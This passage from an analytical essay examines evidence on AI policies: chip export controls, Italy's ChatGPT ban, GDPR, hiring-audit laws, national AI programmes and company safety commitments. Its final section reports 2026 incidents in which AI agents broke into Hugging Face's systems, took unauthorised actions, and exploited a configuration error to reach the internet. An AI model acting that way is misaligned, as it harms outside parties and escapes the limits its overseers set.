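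A study of "the export controls" therefore covers several different treatments, two of which loosened earlier limits. The dates of these treatments are also open to dispute. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the legal status of renting restricted chips abroad as unsettled before November 2026. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the government now maintains that its 2023 rule had already banned such rentals.

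### How Chinese companies kept getting chips

Nvidia first responded by designing around the limits, cutting the speed of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and H800. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates from reported spending that Chinese companies bought at least 200,000 of these chips in 2023. It also cites an estimate that about a million H20s were produced by the end of 2024. The H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, which matters most for training, but it has fast memory and performs about as well as the H100 on some tasks that involve running finished models.

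Chinese companies also stockpiled chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that they did so whenever they expected new restrictions. Stockpiling can mislead researchers who compare purchases just before and just after a ban. Suppose a company normally buys 100 chips a month. Expecting a ban in July, it buys 200 in May, 200 in June and none in July or August. Purchases fall from 400 in the two months before the ban to zero in the two months after, but the four-month total is still 400, the same as it would have been without the ban.

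Estimates of smuggling are rougher. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. If these were all H100s, they would have as much raw computing power as about 700,000 H20s, so a fairly small number of smuggled chips could make a large difference to training. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips after sale, cites reports that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Estimates based on such cases miss undiscovered smuggling.

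Renting chips abroad was another substitute. As demand for advanced chips fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres rented computing to Chinese firms. Those chips count towards the host countries' totals in statistics that sort computers by location.

The Chinese government has also limited supply. By November 2026, the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors. If it would have wanted this even without the American controls, its import limits are a confounder, and attributing the whole shortage to the controls would overstate their effect. If Beijing adopted the limits because it no longer trusted American supply, the limits are part of the controls' effect.

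### Training compute, and the records of it

Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The United States already had much larger cloud-computing companies before the controls, so this difference isn't an estimate of their effect.

Trends provide a little more information. The market research firm IDC estimates that the total performance of computers in China on 16-bit calculations, which are common in AI, grew 3.5-fold in the two years to the end of 2022 and 2.8-fold in the next two. If it had grown 3.5-fold again, the total at the end of 2024 would have been about a quarter higher.

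That extrapolation uses China's past as the counterfactual. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and increased demand for AI chips around the world, so without the controls China's growth might well have sped up. If so, the controls reduced China's growth by much more than the extrapolation suggests. The IDC figures also exclude chips rented abroad and may miss smuggled ones.

Controls can also change the records that researchers use to study them. In the years around 2020, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions against the organisations involved. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues suspect that the chip controls gave owners a further reason for secrecy, especially owners of smuggled chips. They conclude that this has had little effect on their data, because the Chinese systems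 they found consistently make up 10–20% of IDC's total. But the share moved within that range, and that was enough to distort annual growth:

| Year | Growth in IDC's total for China | Growth in the Chinese systems Pilz and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 107% | 79% |
| 2022 | 68% | 84% |
| 2023 | 60% | 21% |
| 2024 | 74% | 249% |

IDC's figures show little of the pattern in the right-hand column, which on its own might suggest that the controls nearly halted China's growth in 2023 and then stopped working.

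Developers may also hide which chips they use. In 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had trained a new model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. If restricted chips are the most likely to go unreported, public records will make the controls look more effective than they are.

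### Copying code before and after each control

The controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. A company that fears losing access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer them. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that users make in their own accounts.

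They studied the weeks around four American policy events: a law subsidising chipmaking in August 2022, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference-in-differences estimate is

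(change in the Chinese group) − (change in the American group) = 0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

or about one extra fork a week for every eight projects.

The subtraction removes anything that raised forking by the same amount in both groups, such as worldwide excitement about AI. The remaining 0.131 can be read as the effect of the policies only if forking would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policies. The workplace study by He and colleagues relies on the same assumption, known as parallel trends.

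An event study provides an indirect check on this assumption. It estimates the difference between the groups separately for each week before and after the event. If the groups were already drifting apart, they would probably have kept doing so without the policy. Jin and colleagues used five-week windows, which give little time to detect a drift. They also measured every change from the week before the event, so an unusual baseline week affects every estimate. The week before the controls of 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, when many Chinese programmers were off work, so their activity would have risen the following week even without the controls.

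To address such problems, Jin and colleagues also calculated a triple difference. They measured the same gap between the groups for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted it. This removes the effect of the holiday if the holiday reduced forking of both kinds of project equally, but it doesn't remove the effect of a new language model such as DeepSeek's V3, which was released on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls. A popular Chinese release could raise forking more in China than in the United States.

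American developers are also a poor control group because the same policies affect them, which is another case of interference. If the export controls led Chinese companies to release better open models and American developers copied those too, the subtraction would remove part of the effect.

It is uncertain which forks were Chinese and which were American, because Jin and colleagues classed them by time of day, counting those made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the times are in UTC, the standard for GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day, and the American group only six. If the Chinese group started with 0.9 forks per project and the American group with 0.3, a 10% rise in both would add 0.09 and 0.03, and the method would find a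 difference of 0.06 even though both groups grew at the same rate. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since one increase in the study was 12 times the other, but it could explain part of it.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the policies and forking. A jump lasting a few weeks would explain little of China's longer-term shift towards open models. The Chinese government was already encouraging open collaboration in 2015. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese developers first built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, so Meta's decision to release it is a rival explanation for the shift.

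Economists have long used event studies of share prices, which react to news within days. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after export controls hit their Chinese customers. It found no evidence that suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in allied countries. The $130 billion figure estimates the cost to American firms, which can be large even if the controls do little to slow their Chinese customers.

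### Building a synthetic China

If no single country is a good comparison, a weighted mixture of several, called a synthetic control, may be better. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) used this method to study a tobacco-control programme in California, comparing the state with a mixture of others chosen to match its earlier smoking trends.

An invented example shows how it could work for chips. Suppose China's AI computing grew by 80% a year before the controls, while Country A's grew by 100% and Country B's by 50%. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B would have matched China's growth:

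0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

After the controls, A grows by 90% a year and B by 40%, so the synthetic China grows by 70%. If the real China grows by 60%, the estimated effect is −10 percentage points a year. Researchers would match many years rather than one, then repeat the comparison for countries that faced no controls. If ten-point gaps were common there too, the Chinese gap would be weak evidence of an effect.

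Now suppose Country A is Malaysia, and ten points of its growth came from data centres built to serve Chinese companies. Without the controls, A would have grown by 80% and the synthetic China by 64%, so the true effect is −4 points. The controls helped the comparison country, which makes them look more damaging to China than they were.

The real countries available for comparison with China are also few, and they have little computing power. Combined, all countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues found. The United States has enough to be compared with China, but it wrote the controls.

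### China's own chips

Restricting foreign chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic ones, but restricting chipmaking equipment makes those chips harder to produce. American exports of this equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through other countries. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Dutch ban on exporting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, should in principle stop China from making the most advanced chips.

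Chinese chips have improved but still lag behind Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips are roughly equivalent to 5,000–5,500 Nvidia Blackwells. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. It identified only one well-known developer, Zhipu AI, that had trained on Huawei chips, but many developers didn't disclose their hardware.

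In 2014, China adopted the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so the export controls do not explain all of Huawei's progress. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that such restrictions have encouraged Chinese firms to replace foreign technology, so the controls may well have sped up a process already under way.

### Did the controls help or hinder DeepSeek?

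In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose low cost and strong performance surprised investors. DeepSeek had used H800s for both R1 and V3. Abiri cites a Brookings commentary suggesting that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Gupta and colleagues had already called hardware controls futile, after Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model, on H20s.

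On the other reading, DeepSeek would have made even faster progress with more and better chips. Its H800s were available because of a gap in the 2022 rules, so its success is poor evidence about controls without that gap. Tencent showed that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but it takes about seven H20s to match the raw computing power of one H100.

Both readings can be partly right. Suppose what a developer can achieve depends on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Without controls, a Chinese developer has 100 units of computing power and an efficiency of 1. With controls, it has 40 units, and the shortage drives it to double its efficiency. Its effective computing power is then 80, so the controls have made it more efficient but still slowed it down. To achieve more than it would have without controls, it would have to raise its efficiency above 2.5.

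If the Chinese developer published its better methods, its rivals would benefit too. An American developer with 300 units of computing that adopted them would have the equivalent of 600. Its lead over the Chinese developer would then be 7.5 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 without export controls.

The chip shortage may not have caused all of the efficiency gain. Hunyuan-Large relied on a number format from Google and a training library from Microsoft, and developers everywhere were looking for cheaper methods. Gupta and colleagues note that American university laboratories use similar techniques because they can't get enough good chips. This makes it plausible that scarcity encourages efficiency, but also shows that the scarcity doesn't have to come from export controls.

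Later Chinese models are even harder to interpret. The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also said that its model probably relied on distillation, in which developers use a stronger model to help train their own. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes similar claims about Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. If they are true, Kimi K3 shows that restricted chips get past the controls, but not that China can match American models without advanced chips. Moonshot also ran out of computing power to serve Kimi K3's users and put new subscribers on a waiting list, which suggests that chips were still scarce.

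The size of the remaining capability gap depends on the test. The 2% gap that Abiri cites comes from early 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed in about 20. These tests cover only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The results also can't show how much of the gap is due to chips rather than money, data or experience.

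Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese developers with one another. Some had large stockpiles of chips when the controls began, and others had few. If scarcity drives efficiency, the developers with the fewest chips should have improved their methods most, and companies that later received H200s should then have put less effort into saving computing. Researchers could measure those improvements by running ablations of each company's published methods with the same data and amount of computing. Evidence for the other reading would include internal records of training runs that companies cancelled, shrank or postponed because they lacked chips. Neither kind of evidence would be conclusive, because better-run companies may have both stockpiled more chips and developed better methods.

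The rule of November 2026 makes another comparison possible. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. Researchers could compare developers that rented slightly more than this before the rule with similar ones that rented slightly less. They would need rental records from that period, since companies may now cut their use to stay below the limit. Researchers would also learn little about the largest developers, which need many thousands of chips.

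## What have bans, privacy laws and public funding done to AI development?

The chip export controls left researchers without a good comparison country. Some other policies have come closer to providing one, because they affected one place but not similar places nearby. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if it was outside their control.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April. Three papers used GitHub records to make a difference-in-differences comparison between programmers in Italy and those in neighbouring countries, but they reached different answers. The comparison looks promising because no neighbouring country had a ban and Italian programmers did not control when the ban began or ended.

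The first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared within three weeks and followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a release, a version of a program that is ready to download. The effect had disappeared by the third working day, and it was the only significant result among eight comparisons (four measures of output in each of two groups of users).

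A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output over the first four working days of the ban, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users, meaning those with newer accounts, became slightly more active, and project owners accepted more of their code. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

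Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short a time to judge the ban's effect, because software projects go through long cycles of design, writing and testing. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Beginners lost the most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that they gained. The studies' different lengths may explain part of this conflict. They also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether people did any work each day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did.

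*Beyond Code* also found that knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, was 9.6% higher in Italy after the ban ended, which Bonabi and colleagues attribute to the return of ChatGPT. But their baseline is the eight weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so access alone can't explain the increase. People may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, or publicity about the ban may have attracted new users. Activity in Italy may also have been diverging from activity in neighbouring countries for unrelated reasons, which would cast doubt on the 6.4% as well.

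All three papers measure the effect of announcing a ban, not the effect of being without the tool. Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. Programmers could also switch to rival chatbots or keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect.

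These workarounds hide some of the loss that programmers would have suffered without any such tool. But setting them up also takes time, which Kreitmeir and Raschky thought was the likely cause of the two-day drop in releases. That lost time is part of the ban's effect but doesn't measure how useful ChatGPT is. The ban's effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of losing the tool.

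The estimated 6.4% fall in output is easier to believe if ChatGPT use was widespread and workarounds were rare. If, hypothetically, 30% of programmers had been using ChatGPT and half of them got round the ban, the 15% who lost access would have had to produce about 43% less on average (6.4 ÷ 15) to lower total output by 6.4%. That loss seems implausibly large for an early chatbot with available substitutes. If 60% had been using it and nobody got round the ban, the average loss would be about 11%.

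### Venture investment under Europe's privacy law

The Italian authority was investigating whether OpenAI complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law restricts how companies collect and use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their global revenue. AI developers need data, but the best-known studies of the law's economic effects predate ChatGPT and cover technology companies in general.

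Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared start-ups in the EU with start-ups in the United States. They estimated that in the first four months of enforcement, the number of weekly investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Their published version, which uses data from January 2014 to April 2019, estimated a 26.1% relative fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, as we would expect if the privacy law was responsible.

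Investors had two years' notice of enforcement, and deals with consumer-facing companies had fallen before it began. The 2018 paper's data start in July 2017, so its "before" period includes any such early reaction, which would make the law's total effect look smaller than it was.

American start-ups are also an imperfect comparison group, because the law affected them too. Companies outside Europe must comply if they serve people in the EU, and around May 2018 Apple, Google and other large platforms tightened the rules for developers who depended on them. California passed its own privacy law in June 2018. If these changes discouraged investment in American start-ups, the gap between the two regions understates the damage in Europe.

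Interference could also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American start-ups. Those led by European investors fell by about 13%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that American investors may have moved money into assets the GDPR didn't affect. If some of those assets were American start-ups, each diverted deal would lower the European count and raise the American one.

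In this invented example, each region would have had 100 deals without the law:

| What the law did | EU deals | US deals | Measured gap | True change in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged deals only in the EU | 80 | 100 | −20% | −20% |
| Discouraged deals in both regions | 72 | 90 | −20% | −28% |
| Moved deals from the EU to the US | 89 | 111 | −20% | −11% |

The gap is the same in all three cases. The published study found similar results when it compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, which is some evidence against the third. Money diverted to the United States can't explain that gap, although investors may also have moved money to other countries.

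### The missing apps

A comparison group is even harder to find for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The study compares the store before and after the law took effect. Almost any app could have European users, so there was no large group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison. Other changes to the store in 2018 could therefore be mistaken for effects of the law. From August 2018, for example, Google required new apps to be built for a recent version of Android, which gave developers another reason not to release one. The estimates of a third and a half are probably too high if they include the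 effects of changes like this.

Janßen and colleagues also used a structural model to estimate what the missing apps would have been worth. They calculated that, in the long run, the law reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. The estimate assumes, as before, that the law caused the changes in the store, and it leaves out the value of privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive, so an overall judgement of the law would also have to value that improvement.

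### New York City's hiring algorithms

Investors and app stores leave records of what companies did, but researchers can learn little when companies decide for themselves whether to create a record. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an example. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If the tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

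*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits linked to the law in the first six months, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). An employer can therefore say that its recruiters make the real decisions and that it needs no audit. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), so a large company has little financial reason to be cautious.

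The low number of published audits doesn't show that the law did almost nothing. Suppose that 300 employers in the city used such tools before the law. Afterwards, 100 stop using them, 150 decide that the law doesn't cover them, 30 ignore it and 20 publish an audit. The public sees only 20 audits, but the law has led 120 employers to change what they do. There could also be 20 audits if none of the 300 employers gave up its tools.

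The published ratios are a poor guide to bias in the city's hiring tools, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or conclude that the law doesn't apply. This selection effect would make the tools look fairer than they are. The audits also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

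A better study would measure hiring directly. Researchers could send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after the law, and do the same in a similar city without one. National employers would make poor comparisons if they changed their tools everywhere because of New York's law. Researchers can no longer collect the "before" data for this law, but they could do so in the next city that considers one.

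### Thresholds and bunching

Legislators can leave companies less room for interpretation by setting a numerical threshold, but companies may then adjust their behaviour to stay on the side that suits them. Economists call the resulting cluster of cases just below a threshold "bunching" and have often used it to study how taxpayers respond to tax brackets.

The EU's AI Act has a threshold of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Suppose we expect ten models just below this threshold and eight just above it, based on the number of smaller and larger models. If we find 16 below and two above, about six developers probably kept their models under the limit. The comparison group comes from the same industry in the same year, so researchers don't need to find an unaffected country.

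The method works well for taxes because there are millions of taxpayers and the authorities know their reported incomes. Very few developers train models near 10²⁵ calculations, and many don't publish how much computing they used. Outsiders whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of two can't tell a model just below the threshold from one just above it. Even exact reports might show only that developers had found a favourable way to count.

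Bunching also doesn't measure a law's effect on companies far from the threshold. A developer planning a model 50 times the threshold size won't shrink it to avoid paperwork, though the law may still delay its release. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips are still the clearest case of a company designing around an AI threshold.

The AI Act's effects on investment and release dates are hard to estimate for the same reasons as the GDPR's. The Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and the EU published the text a year before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Other European laws affect the same companies. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta postponed its AI assistant there after a request from the Irish privacy regulator. A comparison of release dates in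 Europe and the United States would include both delays, though neither company attributed its delay to the AI Act.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models that the same company sells in Europe, some with the Act's extra duties and some without, since the same privacy and competition laws apply to both groups. But the models with extra duties are also the most powerful, and companies might release those more cautiously even without the duties.

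### Do national AI programmes make scientists more productive?

Governments also try to speed up AI development, mostly by paying for research, training and computers. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied what happened to AI inventors after their country adopted its first national AI policy. They analysed about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 and policies in 42 countries. They compared inventors in each country that adopted a policy with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

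After a policy began, inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents than expected from the comparison. Each patent also received about 30% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. The number of filings may still have grown. For example, if filings grew by 50% in the comparison countries and by 37% in a country with a policy, the estimated effect would be about −9% (1.37 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 0.91).

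Liu and colleagues argue that the policies encouraged inventors to take more risks. The share of novel patents, those with no close match among other AI patents filed that year, rose by 2.8 percentage points. Novel patents are about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. In the eighth year after a policy began, inventors were producing more of the top 1% of patents than the comparison predicted, although their total number of patents had not recovered. An earlier draft, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, suggests another reason for the fall in patents: governments are not very good at choosing which projects to support.

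The shift towards risk can explain only part of the result. Novel patents receive on average 1.3% more citations than other patents, so a larger share of them should slightly raise average citations, but the average fell by 30%. They also take only about 5% longer to develop, so such a small shift towards them can't account for the 9% fall in filings. For the explanation to work, inventors must also have spent a lot of time on risky projects that never led to a patent, which can't be checked in patent records.

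Another possibility is that governments adopt AI policies because they expect their researchers to fall behind, so the policies appear to cause the decline that prompted them. Liu and colleagues reply that output in the two groups was following similar trends before the policies began, so governments would have had to predict the timing of a decline that hadn't started. They add that official strategies describe AI as an opportunity and don't mention a slump.

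This reply is stronger against a fall in a country's own output than against a surge elsewhere. Because the estimate is relative, a government only has to expect its rivals to speed up, without predicting the exact year. Official strategies often mention rivals. China's share of the world's AI patents grew enormously in this period, which could have made other countries look worse. But Liu and colleagues found similar results when they left out China, the United States or both, so these two countries don't explain the pattern. They also found a much smaller and statistically insignificant fall in patents unrelated to AI, which counts against a general decline in the countries that adopted policies.

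Patents may also be the wrong measure of output. American and British programmes put much of their effort into public research grants and fellowships, and academics often publish their results as papers and free code. If a grant leads an inventor to write two papers instead of filing a patent, the study records a loss of output. Also counting papers and widely used code would show whether inventors had become less productive or were only patenting less.

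Thresholds can help isolate an intervention's effect if applicants can't control which side they end up on. The economist Sabrina Howell (2017) studied grants to small companies from the US Department of Energy, whose officials ranked the applicants before deciding how many to fund. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were probably very similar, and they couldn't aim to land just above it because they didn't know where it would be. Winning a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Governments that rank applicants for AI grants could keep the rankings and let researchers make the same comparison. This would measure a grant's effect on the company that wins it, but not a national programme's effect on the whole country, since the winners may hire researchers whom the losers would otherwise have employed.

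## Do pauses and safety commitments change what developers do?

AI developers sometimes restrict themselves when no law requires it. They promise governments or the public that they will take precautions, and occasionally they stop work on a model because they think it is unsafe to continue. To judge such a promise, we need to know whether the company kept it, whether the promise changed what the company did, and whether that change reduced risk.

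Suppose ten companies promise to let outsiders test their models. Eight do so, but six of those eight would have done it anyway. Then 80% of the companies kept the promise, but it changed the behaviour of only two. If those two make models too weak to do much harm, the promise may not have reduced risk at all. A study that counts how many companies allow testing will find 80% regardless of how many the promise influenced.

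### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

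The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%).

These scores are an imperfect guide even to whether companies kept their promises. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The lowest average was 22.9%, for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The paper's abstract gives 17%, which is the average if the software company Palantir scores zero instead of full marks. Some companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

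The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, a practice Wang and colleagues think the market already encourages. Their automated search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did six months before making any commitment. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, existing practices are a confounder, because they influenced both when a company signed and how well it scored.

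These findings largely agree with a 2024 review by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done and received answers from six. That review can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments either. A better study would apply the same indicators to the year before the commitments, and to similar companies that didn't sign, for a difference-in-differences estimate. But most of the leading American developers signed, so few similar companies are left for comparison.

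### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy used to include what many people read as a promise to pause. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic dropped this language in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of AI development.

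Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

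It may be impossible to observe whether this promise has any effect. If Anthropic always has a close rival, and at least one rival has weak safeguards, neither condition is met. Anthropic could then keep its promise without ever delaying a model.

The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If, for example, the chance of a pause before a dangerous model was 15% with the promise and is 10% without it, dropping the promise reduced that chance by only five percentage points.

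They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. If that is right, dropping the promise may make the company's risk assessments more honest. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, an effect that a study of Anthropic alone would miss.

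OpenAI's policy has a similar condition. In April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Both companies then paused some of their work, mainly reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

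| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | Several weeks for most of the training | Lower-risk training |
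| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Product releases |

The table simplifies the first two pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes what continued in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefly stopped its in-house tests of unreleased models. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.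 A commentary on that post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, describes Anthropic's pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

It is hard to tell whether safety commitments caused these pauses. OpenAI later wrote that it had been acting on its commitment to slow or stop work that it couldn't make safe enough. But a company whose agents have just attacked another business also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. Anthropic paused about five months after it dropped its promise, so a firm promise isn't necessary for a pause. By then, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, though it called the changes in that update mostly clarifications. None of this shows whether a firmer promise would have made the pauses longer or more likely.

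### How much does a pause delay?

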